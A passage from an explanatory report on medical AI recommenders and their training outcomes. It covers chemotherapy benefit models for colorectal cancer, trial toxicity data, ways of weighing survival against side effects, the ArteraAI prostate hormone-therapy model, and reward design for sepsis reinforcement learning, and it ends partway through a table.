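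The most influential feature was the side of the bowel where the tumour started, and the model predicted more benefit for tumours on the left. TRIBE2's investigators recommend three drugs particularly for tumours on the right or with certain mutations. Kayaalp and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be a coincidence.

### What an AUC of 0.919 means here

The team had too few patients to set some aside for testing, so they used leave-one-out testing. For each patient in turn, they fitted both regressions to the other 135 and predicted the remaining patient's benefit, so no patient's own PFS was used to fit the regressions that predicted their benefit. The AUC was 0.919 with all the features, 0.869 with the ten most influential and 0.780 with the top five. The AUCs for the two smaller sets are slightly inflated, because the team chose those features using all 136 patients, including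 the one held out each time.

An AUC requires a yes-or-no label for each patient. Nobody knows whether a given patient benefited from the third drug, because nobody knows how long that patient would have gone without progression on the other treatment. Kayaalp and colleagues instead used the treatment each patient had received as the label, and they counted only patients with a PFS above 270 days, roughly the median on two drugs. The 0.919 is therefore the probability that the model predicts a larger benefit for a long-PFS patient who had three drugs than for one who did not.

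They may have reasoned that a patient who did well must have received the right treatment. But someone who went 300 days on two drugs might have gone 400 on three.

A hypothetical trial shows how weakly this AUC reflects benefit. In the trial, 200 patients have an 80 percent chance of passing 270 days on three drugs and a 40 percent chance on two. Another 200 have a 60 percent chance on either. Researchers randomise half of each group to three drugs and the rest to two, and a perfect model identifies which patients benefit from three. Among those who pass 270 days, 80 of the 140 on three drugs belong to the group that benefits, compared with 40 of the 100 on two. The model's AUC is only 0.59.

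A useless model can have a much higher AUC. If a hospital gives three drugs mainly to young patients, age alone will separate the two treatment groups well, whether or not young patients benefit more. A very high AUC would even be a warning, because it would mean the groups have few similar patients to compare.

The estimate is also uncertain: even if all six patients on three drugs passed 270 days, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.77 to 1. Kayaalp and colleagues did not separately test how accurately either regression predicts PFS. They describe their findings as hypothesis-generating and plan a prospective study at several hospitals.

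### Three drugs against two in randomised trials

TRIBE2 enrolled 679 patients at 58 Italian centres (Cremolini, Antoniotti and colleagues, *Upfront FOLFOXIRI plus bevacizumab and reintroduction after progression versus mFOLFOX6 plus bevacizumab*). One group started with three chemotherapy drugs and was due to restart them after progression, while the other started with two and was due to switch to a different pair. Both groups also received bevacizumab. CHARTA, a smaller German trial, tested adding irinotecan to FOLFOX and bevacizumab (Schmoll, Mann and colleagues, 2023, *Efficacy and quality of life for FOLFOX/bevacizumab +/− irinotecan*). The table compares three chemotherapy drugs with two, and "severe" means grade 3 or 4.

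| Trial | Median PFS in months (hazard ratio) | Median OS in months (hazard ratio) | Severe diarrhoea | Severe neutropenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE2 | 12.0 v 9.8 (0.74) | 27.4 v 22.5 (0.82) | 17% v 5% | 50% v 21% |
| CHARTA | 12.0 v 10.3 (0.83) | 28.0 v 24.0 (0.82) | 16% v 12% | 20% v 14% |

Both differences were statistically significant in TRIBE2 but not in CHARTA, which had 250 patients and produced estimates close to TRIBE2's. An earlier Italian trial, TRIBE, found a median OS of 29.8 months on three drugs and 25.8 on two, according to *Updates on the Management of Colorectal Cancer in Older Adults* (2024). *Clinical impact of neutropenia and febrile neutropenia in metastatic colorectal cancer patients* cites a pooled analysis of five trials that confirmed the survival advantage.

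Longer PFS therefore came with longer survival on average, unlike in BELLINI, where venetoclax lengthened PFS but not survival. A model trained on OS instead of PFS would probably still favour three drugs for many patients. Both labels are weak here because they omit non-fatal side effects.

Serious side effects were more common with three drugs than with two. In TRIBE2, 7 percent of patients on three drugs had febrile neutropenia (fever with too few white cells to fight infection), compared with 3 percent on two. The published version, *Upfront FOLFOXIRI plus bevacizumab and reintroduction after progression*, also reports serious adverse events in 25 percent of patients on three drugs and 17 percent on two. In CHARTA, doctors reduced the dose in 17.1 percent of treatment cycles with three drugs and 8.9 percent with two. Severe fatigue or weakness affected 9 percent and 3 percent of patients,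 respectively.

Counting only severe events can miss much of what patients go through. *Cetuximab plus FOLFOXIRI versus cetuximab plus FOLFOX as conversion regimen* reports on TRICE, a trial that combined chemotherapy with a different antibody. Severe diarrhoea (grade 3 or above) affected 5.9 percent of patients on three chemotherapy drugs and none on two, but diarrhoea of any grade affected 73.5 percent and 23 percent, respectively. A developer who recorded only severe events would miss most of this difference, even though weeks of moderate diarrhoea can keep someone at home.

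### One predicted gain and three decisions

Suppose a model predicts that three patients would each gain 2.2 months of PFS from a third drug, the difference between the medians in TRIBE2. A recommender that maximises PFS would recommend adding the drug for all three patients.

Suppose a doctor asks each patient how many months of PFS they would give up to avoid severe diarrhoea, and how many to avoid febrile neutropenia. For each event, multiplying those months by the added risk gives a penalty in months of PFS. The table uses the added risks seen in TRIBE2 for the fit patient and invented risks for the frail patients.

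| Patient | Added risk of severe diarrhoea | Added risk of febrile neutropenia | Months given up to avoid each | Net gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 12 points | 4 points | 4 and 8 | +1.4 |
| Frail, with the same preferences | 35 points | 15 points | 4 and 8 | −0.4 |
| Frail, but readier to accept side effects | 35 points | 15 points | 2 and 4 | +0.9 |

For the frail patient with the same preferences as the fit one, the calculation is 2.2 − (0.35 × 4) − (0.15 × 8) = −0.4, so two drugs would be better. The other frail patient faces the same risks but would still be better off with three drugs.

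The fit patient would have to give both harms nearly three times as much weight before two drugs became the better choice, so for patients like those in TRIBE2, the recommendation based on PFS may often stay the same when severe toxicity is included. It is least reliable for frail patients, and the trials contain little information about them. TRIBE2 accepted people aged 71 to 75 only if they were fully active, and it excluded anyone older.

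### How the missing outcomes go missing

In routine care, doctors often describe side effects in free text, such as "some loose stools, coping", instead of assigning a grade. Software can search these notes, but if they don't mention a symptom, the patient may not have had it, or nobody may have asked about it or written it down.

Doctors also record fewer symptoms than patients report. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio and colleagues, 2015) compared doctors' and patients' reports of six side effects among 1,090 patients in three randomised trials. When patients reported a side effect, doctors did not record it in 41 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the symptom. Even when patients chose the most severe rating, doctors did not record it in 13 to 50 percent of cases.

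A model trained on doctors' toxicity grades would therefore underestimate the harm and favour treatments whose side effects are easy to overlook. A blood test shows a low neutrophil count, but nausea or fatigue is recorded only if the patient mentions it and the doctor writes it down. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes PRO-CTCAE, a patient-reported version of the standard grading system that covers the symptoms patients can judge for themselves.

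Asking patients about their symptoms can also change their care. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* reviews a trial by Basch and colleagues in which patients assigned to report symptoms electronically survived for 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months under usual care.

Patients' reports can also serve as a label. *Using machine learning to predict individual patient toxicities from cancer treatments* (Cole, Clemons and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on a survey of 360 people with early breast cancer who had hot flushes. The label was whether a patient rated the flushes as a serious problem, and the model predicted this with an AUC of 0.731.

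But that model would not help anyone choose a treatment. Its most important input was the number of hot flushes a week, which a doctor cannot know before treatment starts. Knowing whether the patient took hormone therapy, a common cause of hot flushes, added almost nothing to its accuracy. Everyone in the analysis already had hot flushes and 89 percent took hormone therapy, so the survey data contained little information about which treatments cause them.

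Questionnaires have a different problem, because the people who feel worst may be the least likely to fill them in. In CHARTA, 95.4 percent of patients completed the questionnaire at the start, 72.6 percent at week 8, 59.5 percent at week 16 and 43.5 percent at week 24. Among those who answered, quality of life was similar in the two groups, with an average overall score during the first phase of treatment of 58.8 out of 100 on three drugs and 59.8 on two. Schmoll and colleagues conclude that adding irinotecan did not diminish quality of life.

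Missing answers could hide a real difference. Suppose 40 of 100 patients on three drugs feel poorly and score 40 on a questionnaire, while the rest score 70, for an average of 58. On two drugs, only 20 of 100 feel poorly, and the average is 64. If a quarter of the patients who feel poorly return the questionnaire and three quarters of the others do, the averages among those who reply are 64.5 and 67.7, a difference of about three points instead of six. Calling a random sample of the patients who did not reply can correct some of this bias, as discussed in the case on care programmes.

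A recommender would also need to know how quality of life differs between treatments for particular kinds of patient, but CHARTA had few quality-of-life responses at week 24. Among patients whose tumours might later have become operable, the average score was 53.6 for the seven on three drugs and 62.9 for the 11 on two. Among patients without symptoms, it was 64.2 for the ten on three drugs and 50.0 for the six on two. The differences run in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant.

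### Whether longer PFS means better quality of life

PFS might already capture some of a patient's quality of life, because a growing tumour causes pain and fatigue. *Evaluating Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate Outcome for Health-Related Quality of Life* (Kovic, Jin and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on 38 randomised trials with 13,979 patients and 12 types of cancer. For each trial, it compared the difference in median PFS between the treatment groups with the difference in how their quality of life changed. A positive slope means that treatments with larger PFS gains also tend to do better on quality of life.

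| Aspect of quality of life | Trials | Slope (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 30 | 0.12 (−0.27 to 0.52) |
| Physical | 20 | −0.20 (−0.62 to 0.23) |
| Emotional | 13 | 0.78 (−0.05 to 1.60) |

None of the slopes differs clearly from zero. The emotional slope comes closest, which would make sense if good scan results reassure people. But the average PFS gain was only 1.9 months, so the trials had limited power to detect the effect of a long delay. Trials that stop sending questionnaires at progression also miss the decline that follows, and so would understate the value of delaying progression. Kovic and colleagues recommend measuring quality of life directly and for long enough.

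More recent reviews also find that a gain in PFS often comes without a gain in quality of life. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (2025) counts 28 trials with a surrogate as the primary endpoint. Twenty-one assessed quality of life, and five of those found an improvement. In trials with OS as a primary endpoint, 12 of 39 found an improvement.

Lung cancer trials give PFS somewhat more support. In *Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* (2023), quality of life improved in 26 of the 60 trials that met their PFS endpoint and in only four of the other 21. It also improved in 13 of the 30 trials in which the treatment lengthened OS, but that association was not statistically significant. A developer who replaced PFS with OS would therefore still have to measure quality of life separately. MedPath's *Phase 3 Oncology Trials Rarely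 Demonstrate Meaningful Survival and Quality of Life* reports an analysis of 791 trials in which 6 percent of treatments improved both.

Individual patients who feel worse tend to have a worse prognosis. *Association of change in health-related quality of life and treatment discontinuation* analyses two trials in metastatic breast cancer and finds that worsening quality of life was associated with a higher hazard of progression and death. This is compatible with Kovic and colleagues' results because a correlation across patients need not hold across trials, as in the myeloma case.

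### Ways to include several outcomes

Even if a dataset contains survival, toxicity and quality of life, developers have to decide how to use them in a recommendation. A hypothetical patient with four options illustrates this decision.

| Option | Predicted OS in months | Risk of severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 28 | 55% |
| Two drugs, standard schedule | 24 | 35% |
| Two drugs, alternative schedule | 23 | 40% |
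| One drug | 18 | 15% |

**A weighted score** subtracts a penalty for toxicity from survival: score = OS − *w* × risk. The weight *w* is the number of months of survival a patient would give up to avoid severe toxicity that was otherwise certain. The recommendation depends on this number, but medical records do not contain it. Three drugs score highest when *w* is 10 (22.5), the standard pair when it is 25 (15.25), and the single drug when it is 40 (12).

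Developers can choose that number themselves, survey doctors or the public, or ask each patient. A fixed weight is simple, but it applies one group's preferences to everyone, and users may not realise it is there. The bonus for newer drugs in the lung cancer tool was a fixed weight that its developers set but did not publish. Individual weights reflect differences between patients, but people find it hard to weigh a side effect they have not experienced, and may answer differently a month later. A score that adds up the outcomes also treats a month of life as worth the same to someone expecting to live three months as to someone expecting to live 30.

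**A toxicity limit** removes every option above a chosen risk and then maximises survival among the rest. With a limit of 40 percent, the patient would receive the standard pair. This method is easy to explain and does not require anyone to weigh months of survival against side effects. But lowering the limit from 35 to 34 percent would change the recommendation to one drug and shorten the patient's predicted survival by six months. Below the limit, the method ignores toxicity, so it would choose an option with a 34 percent risk over one with a 5 percent risk for a single extra week. Somebody still has to set the limit, and the predicted risks are rarely accurate enough to justify such a sharp boundary.

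**Quality-adjusted survival time** counts a month in poor health as less than a month in good health. One version, Q-TWiST, divides survival into time with significant side effects (TOX), time without side effects or progression (TWiST) and time after progression (REL, for relapse):

Q-TWiST = *u*₁ × TOX + TWiST + *u*₂ × REL

Both *u*₁ and *u*₂ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose three drugs give a patient four months with side effects, seven good months and 14 months after progression, while two drugs give one, eight and 14. Three drugs add two months to both PFS and OS. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both 0.5, three drugs also have the higher Q-TWiST, at 16 months compared with 15.5. If *u*₁ drops to 0.2 because the patient minds side effects more, and *u*₂ stays at 0.5, two drugs have the higher Q-TWiST, at 15.2 months compared with 14.8.

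The method accounts for how long side effects last, which a simple risk does not. But it treats all months with significant side effects alike, whether the problem is a rash or repeated vomiting, and it needs accurate dates for when side effects began and ended. The result can also be misread, because a drug that lengthens PFS can raise quality-adjusted measures without making patients feel any better from day to day. *Tailored Treatment Strategies in First Line Therapy for Ovarian Cancer Patients* describes two trials of maintenance drugs, SOLO1 and PRIMA, in which quality-adjusted measures improved although quality-of-life scores did not differ meaningfully from those on placebo.

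Software can **show only the options that no other option beats on every outcome**, so nobody has to choose weights in advance. The alternative schedule in the table has shorter survival and a higher risk of toxicity than the standard one, so the software can discard it. Each of the other three has some advantage over each of its rivals, and the doctor and patient choose among them. *Combining Correlated Outcomes and Surrogate Endpoints in a Network Meta-Analysis*, which compares drugs across trials, already presents part of this information by ranking 12 colorectal regimens separately for different outcomes, including severe adverse events.

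This approach leaves the difficult decision to the patient and clinician, who may have 15 minutes to make it. The list of options can also become long, because with enough outcomes almost every treatment is best at something. The alternative schedule, for example, would return to the list if it caused slightly less nerve damage. Uncertain predictions also make it harder to discard an option when the differences are small, and these two schedules differ by only one month and five percentage points. The developers still have some influence over the decision, since they choose which outcomes to display.

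### Using patients' reports to predict survival

In the 2025 preprint *Improving Surrogate Endpoints for Survival Prediction Through Integration of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues add patients' own reports to surrogate endpoints to predict survival better.

Patient-reported outcomes are likely to help with prediction. The ASCO Post's *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Overall Survival in Cancer* describes a review by Huang and colleagues, who found that patients' reports at the start of a trial help predict survival even after adjustment for clinical factors. The review covered 69 randomised trials with 44,030 patients, according to MIMS's *Patient-reported outcomes prognostic of cancer survival* (2025). A preprint, *Leveraging Longitudinal Patient-Reported Outcomes Trajectories to Predict Survival in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, uses the course of symptoms over time to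 predict survival in 481 patients. All of them were in the placebo group of one trial, so the analysis cannot show whether a treatment that relieves symptoms also lengthens life.

A model that used patients' reports only to predict survival would count a symptom only to the extent that it predicted an earlier death, even if its predictions were accurate. In the breast cancer trials, worsening on 13 of 15 quality-of-life scales, all except constipation and diarrhoea, had a statistically significant association with shorter survival. If colorectal cancer followed the same pattern, the model would give little or no weight to diarrhoea, one of the main harms of three-drug chemotherapy.

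## Prostate cancer: a recommendation built on a better-tested surrogate

Radiotherapy can cure prostate cancer that has not spread. Doctors often add about four months of hormone therapy, which blocks the production or action of testosterone, the hormone most prostate cancers need to grow. But most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body), and hormone therapy has unpleasant side effects. ArteraAI, a model from the American company Artera, uses biopsy images and clinical data to predict which men will benefit from hormone therapy. Unlike the developers of the lung and colorectal cancer models, Spratt, Tang and colleagues tested it on data from a randomised trial (*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, 2023).

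### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

A test can predict how likely a cancer is to spread, or how much a treatment would change that likelihood. The table shows two invented tests for men considering hormone therapy.

| Test result | Risk of metastasis without hormone therapy | Risk with hormone therapy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk test, high | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Risk test, low | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
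| Benefit test, positive | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Benefit test, negative | 10% | 10% | None |

The risk test is useful because men with a high result have more to gain from hormone therapy, but the therapy halves the risk in both of the test's groups. The benefit test finds men whom hormone therapy does not help at all. An estimate of risk could not have found them, because both of the benefit test's groups have the same starting risk of 10 percent.

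Guidelines have mostly relied on risk. HealthDay's *Adverse Pathological Features Do Not Predict Benefit of Hormone Therapy* (2026) describes an analysis by Kishan and colleagues of five trials of radiotherapy after surgery, with 4,781 patients. Survival was worse among men whose tumours had more adverse features, but the relative benefit of hormone therapy did not clearly depend on the number of features. Men with many adverse features might still gain more in absolute terms, as in the invented risk test.

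### Training on trials that did not randomise hormone therapy

Spratt and colleagues built the model in three steps.

1. A neural network learned to recognise visual features in more than 2.5 million small patches of biopsy images from four trials. It had no information about what happened to the patients.
2. Another network combined these features with clinical data and treatment for 2,024 men from two of the trials. The outcome was the time to distant metastasis, and the network produced a score that was higher for men with a larger expected benefit from hormone therapy.
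3. The team called a man "model-positive" if his score was above the 67th percentile. They chose this cut-off because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between the groups in part of the development data, and because it left both groups reasonably large.

The second step used two trials. In RTOG 9910, all patients received hormone therapy, for either 16 or 36 weeks. In RTOG 0126, which compared radiation doses, no patients received it. The model therefore learned the effect of hormone therapy by comparing patients in different trials, who may have differed in other ways. This confounding could have made the model worse, but it could not bias the later test, because that test used a trial that had randomised hormone therapy.

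### The test in NRG/RTOG 9408

NRG/RTOG 9408 randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. Biopsy images were available for 1,594 of the 1,974 patients, and median follow-up was 14.9 years. The hazard ratios in the table compare hormone therapy with no hormone therapy and account for deaths from other causes.

| Patients | Distant metastasis within 15 years, with v without | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Death from prostate cancer within 15 years, with v without | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
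|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,594) | 5.9% v 9.8% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) | 4.4% v 8.6% | 0.52 (0.35–0.78) |
| Model-positive (543) | 4.0% v 14.4% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) | 2.6% v 12.7% | 0.28 (0.14–0.57) |
| Model-negative (1,051) | 6.9% v 7.4% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) | 5.3% v 6.5% | 0.74 (0.45–1.22) |

Showing that the model predicts benefit requires an interaction test, which compares the treatment effects in the two groups directly. A significant effect in only one group would not be enough, because chance or a difference in group size can produce that pattern. For distant metastasis, the ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.34/0.92, or 0.37, and the published intervals imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.78. In the preprint of the study, Spratt and colleagues report an interaction p-value of 0.01.

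This is much stronger evidence than an AUC because it compares treatment effects directly. Hormone therapy could still help model-negative men. Their risk of metastasis was 0.5 percentage points lower with the drugs, and the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 3.7 points.

Most model-positive men do not benefit from hormone therapy, although Artera writes in a sample test report that a positive result means the patient "will likely benefit" from it. In the trial, about 14 in 100 model-positive men developed metastases within 15 years without the drugs, compared with 4 in 100 with them. About 10 in 100 therefore avoided a metastasis over that time, while the other 90 would have had the same result with or without the drugs.

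The team finalized the model before testing it and gave it to two biostatisticians whom they describe as independent. The paper lists both as working for Artera, so replication by outside researchers would be valuable.

### ICECaP and metastasis-free survival

The Intermediate Clinical Endpoints in Cancer of the Prostate (ICECaP) collaboration pooled randomised trials to find outcomes that could stand in for overall survival. *A Repurposing Programme Evaluating Transdermal Oestradiol Patches* reports that ICECaP found outcomes based on metastasis to be usable surrogates in localised prostate cancer if a trial is designed to detect a large enough treatment effect. The programme now uses metastasis-free survival (MFS) as the main outcome for patients whose cancer has not spread. MFS is the time from randomisation until distant metastasis or death from any cause.

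Outcomes based on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood, have performed worse as surrogates. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* cites two meta-analyses in which a PSA-based outcome failed as a surrogate for overall survival, although the time to a PSA rise had met the Prentice criteria within one trial. Hormone therapy suppresses PSA production directly, so Spratt and colleagues expected it to delay a PSA rise in every group, whether or not it controlled the cancer. They therefore did not use PSA as a training outcome.

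Some of the agreement between MFS and OS is automatic, because both count every death before metastasis. In NRG/RTOG 9408, 88 percent of MFS events were deaths, which also count towards OS, and only 12 percent were metastases.

### Distant metastasis does not count deaths

ArteraAI's developers trained it on distant metastasis, not MFS. The two endpoints are easy to confuse. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a statement from a working group of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, summarises the study as showing that hormone therapy improved MFS in model-positive patients, but the study's main result was for distant metastasis. The difference between the endpoints matters if a treatment causes deaths.

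Suppose 1,000 men have radiotherapy alone and 100 develop metastases. Another 1,000 also take a drug that has no effect on the cancer but kills 100 men early from heart disease. If those 100 men had the same risk of metastasis as everyone else, about ten would have developed it, so the drug group has about 90 cases. The analysis keeps the men who died in the denominator as people who never had a metastasis, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.90 in the drug's favour. MFS would count the 100 deaths and show the harm.

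There is no sign that this explains the result in NRG/RTOG 9408, where model-positive men on hormone therapy also had fewer deaths from prostate cancer. But that outcome, too, excludes deaths from other causes. Spratt and colleagues found no clear difference between model-positive and model-negative men in the benefit for metastasis-free survival or overall survival (interaction p-values of 0.31 and 0.23).

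They argue that MFS and OS are poor training targets for such a model because 78 percent of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer. A model trained on OS would mostly learn to recognise men with other serious illnesses. This is a good reason to train on distant metastasis, but a man deciding whether to take the drugs still needs to know their net effect.

The trial was also far too small to settle the question. If hormone therapy affects only deaths from prostate cancer, which made up 22 percent of all deaths, the hazard ratios of 0.28 and 0.74 for those deaths would become about 0.84 and 0.94 for death from any cause. Detecting a difference that small would take several thousand deaths even on favourable assumptions, and the trial had 1,594 patients. The lack of an interaction for overall survival is therefore weak evidence against the model, but it also does not show whether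 following the model's advice lengthens life.

### Surrogacy within model-defined groups

ICECaP's result concerns average effects in whole trials, so it may not hold in every subgroup. Model-negative men are a difficult case because ICECaP's support for metastasis-based outcomes depends on a large treatment effect, and the model predicts a small one for them. If hormone therapy barely changes their risk of metastasis, its effect on their survival may depend mainly on its effects on the heart and other organs.

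Researchers could check this by scoring patients in trials of hormone therapy, then comparing the effects on MFS and OS separately in model-positive and model-negative men. They would need stored biopsy slides, which were missing for 22 percent of eligible patients in the five trials Spratt and colleagues used. They would also need many more than five trials, because each trial contributes only one data point per group.

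### Harms the model does not predict

Hormone therapy can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, erectile problems, muscle loss, fat gain and bone thinning. Spratt and colleagues also mention possible harm to the heart and brain. ArteraAI predicts none of these effects, so it cannot distinguish a man who would tolerate the drugs well from one with heart disease who might not.

The omission matters less when the recommendation is against treatment. A man who does not take the drugs avoids all their side effects, so nobody has to predict which ones he would have had. Among 1,000 men like those in the trial, about 660 would be model-negative. If none of them took hormone therapy, the trial's estimate implies about three more cases of metastasis over 15 years, with a confidence interval from 18 fewer to 24 more. But they would all avoid four months of side effects.

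Counting the harms of hormone therapy would strengthen the case for withholding it from model-negative men but weaken the case for giving it to model-positive men, especially those whose risk of metastasis is already low. If a man has a 2.5 percent risk over ten years without hormone therapy, a hazard ratio of 0.34 lowers it by about 1.7 percentage points. He might reasonably decide that this is not worth the side effects.

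### Regulation and use in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the FDA authorised the software ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's ten-year risks of distant metastasis and death from prostate cancer (FDA, 2025). The authorisation does not cover predicting the benefit of hormone therapy. The authorised software uses only the biopsy images. Any clinical data that a laboratory enters appear in the report but do not affect the result.

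In the FDA validation study of 886 patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1 percent in the high-risk category and 3.3 percent in the low-risk category. Among patients labelled low-risk, the risk was 9.0 percent for African American men and 2.9 percent for others. The study included only 72 African American men, so the 9.0 percent estimate is very uncertain.

The hormone-therapy prediction is part of a separate product, the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which Artera sells in the United States as a laboratory-developed test. The two products have similar names and are easy to confuse, and HLTH (2025) described the authorised software as offering both prognostic and predictive information.

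*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines include the test as an option for classifying risk. That is a narrower use than deciding who should have hormone therapy. A 2026 review, *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, describes such models as promising but not fully ready for deployment, partly because the evidence often comes from reanalyses of completed trials.

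Wegener and colleagues report interim results from ASTuTE, an Australian study of how the test affects decisions. Doctors and patients recorded a joint decision about hormone therapy before and after seeing the result. Among the first 200 patients, 55 (27.5 percent) changed their decision. Of the 74 who had planned to have hormone therapy, 52 decided against it, while only three of the other 126 decided to have it.

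The test was positive for only 30 of the 200 men, and 17 of those 30 chose not to have hormone therapy. Risk seems to explain many of these choices. Among the men who tested positive, 12 of the 13 with a ten-year metastasis risk below 3 percent declined the drugs, whereas 12 of the 17 men at higher risk accepted them. Doctors and patients were combining the predicted benefit with the predicted risk, which the model's positive or negative result does not do.

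ASTuTE had no control group, and Artera was a partner in the research. Doctors may have become more willing to withhold hormone therapy simply because they were taking part. Results for cancer outcomes and quality of life are still to come. Artera's American registry, DIRECT-AI, enrolled its first patient in 2026, but it only observes patients who get the test as part of ordinary care.

### What a prospective trial would have to show

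Because NRG/RTOG 9408 randomised hormone therapy, confounding is unlikely to explain the difference between model-positive and model-negative men. ICECaP adds evidence that preventing metastasis can lengthen survival. But researchers applied the model to 9408 after the trial ended, so no doctor used it to choose a treatment.

Radiotherapy has also changed since then. Men in the older trials mostly received conventional doses, and Wegener and colleagues note that hormone therapy may add less benefit at the higher doses now in use. Decipher, a rival test that measures gene activity in the tumour, has some evidence from a trial with higher doses. Veracyte (2026), the company that sells the test, reports an analysis of 395 of the 1,492 patients in NRG/RTOG 0815. Hormone therapy reduced ten-year metastasis risk by 8 percentage points in men with intermediate or high scores and by 1 percentage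 point in men with low scores (interaction p < 0.001). The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) describes this analysis as retrospective too, and the analysis's main outcome was again distant metastasis.

A prospective trial could randomise model-negative men receiving modern radiotherapy to have hormone therapy or not. It would have to show that leaving out the drugs improves quality of life without causing an unacceptable number of metastases or deaths. MFS alone could hide an increase in metastases. If 12 percent of MFS events were metastases, as in 9408, a 50 percent increase in metastases would raise the MFS hazard ratio only to about 1.06. A trial designed to rule out a ratio of 1.27, as the oestradiol patch programme plans to do with about 510 events, could easily miss that increase. Researchers would need to report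 metastases separately from deaths and follow the men for long enough to count both.

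## Sepsis: short-term rewards standing in for survival

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Besides antibiotics, intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Fluids can restore blood flow to the organs, but too much can build up in the lungs or damage the kidneys. Doctors adjust both treatments every few hours, with little firm evidence about the best doses. The best early approach to septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, is unknown, according to a randomised trial listed on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal.

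A sepsis recommender has to plan a sequence of treatments, whereas the cancer models recommended one at a time. The fluid a patient receives at noon affects what the patient needs at four o'clock, so developers use reinforcement learning. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 reinforcement-learning studies from the previous decade, 16 of them about drug doses. Some developers reward the model only for survival, while others also reward it for surrogates during treatment, such as better test results.

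### One result after eighteen decisions

Most of these systems divide a patient's stay into four-hour windows. In each window, the software chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. A typical dataset runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, so a complete record has 18 windows, which allow more than 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences. Each patient receives one sequence and has one outcome. If the patient survives, the algorithm has to determine which of the 18 decisions helped and which did harm that the patient overcame. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

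The usual algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count a little less. If *r* is zero until the patient dies or recovers, the value of the first decision depends on a chain of estimates about all the later ones, and errors can build up along the chain.

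The best-known system, the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), nevertheless used only a final reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system earned 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and lost 100 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99, so the penalty for a death after 18 windows was still about 84 percent of the penalty for an immediate death. To make learning feasible, Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups and treated everyone in a group as if they were in the same state.

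This reward is close to the target outcome, and Riachi and colleagues consider it simpler and less prone to misspecification than the alternatives. But learning from it requires more data. Nanayakkara (2022) points out in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* that it also treats all survivors alike, although many return to hospital or die early.

### A reward for organ function and lactate

To give the algorithm feedback every four hours, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards based on two measurements. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score runs from 0 to 24 and rises as organs fail. Lactate is a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for moving from one window to the next is

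*r* = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It barely alters small changes but limits large ones, so a change in lactate adds or subtracts at most 2 points. At the end, the system receives 15 points if the patient survives intensive care and loses 15 if the patient dies. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants so that the short-term rewards would not outweigh the final one.

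The formula gives lactate far more weight than organ failure. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate adds 1.52 points to the reward, while a one-point fall in the SOFA score adds 0.125. The SOFA score would have to fall by 13 points in a single window to add more than that fall in lactate.

Researchers still use the 2017 formula. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose doses, consult a simulator that predicts the patient's response, and revise its proposal. The training reward includes the formula with all three constants and the same 15 points for survival or death, plus a 10-point penalty for breaking treatment guidelines. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with weights set by clinicians.

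*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing treatment-recommendation systems, uses a closely related reward for sepsis. It combines a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for using vasopressors. *MedGym* tracks lactate separately as a safety measure and leaves it out of the reward, so a system cannot raise its score by changing lactate alone.

### Points for lactate that falls and rises again

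If a patient's lactate falls from 4 to 3 to 2 mmol/L and then returns to 4, the formula awards points even though there is no net change. The last column shows the same calculation without tanh.

| Change in lactate | Reward with tanh | Reward without tanh |
|---|---|---|
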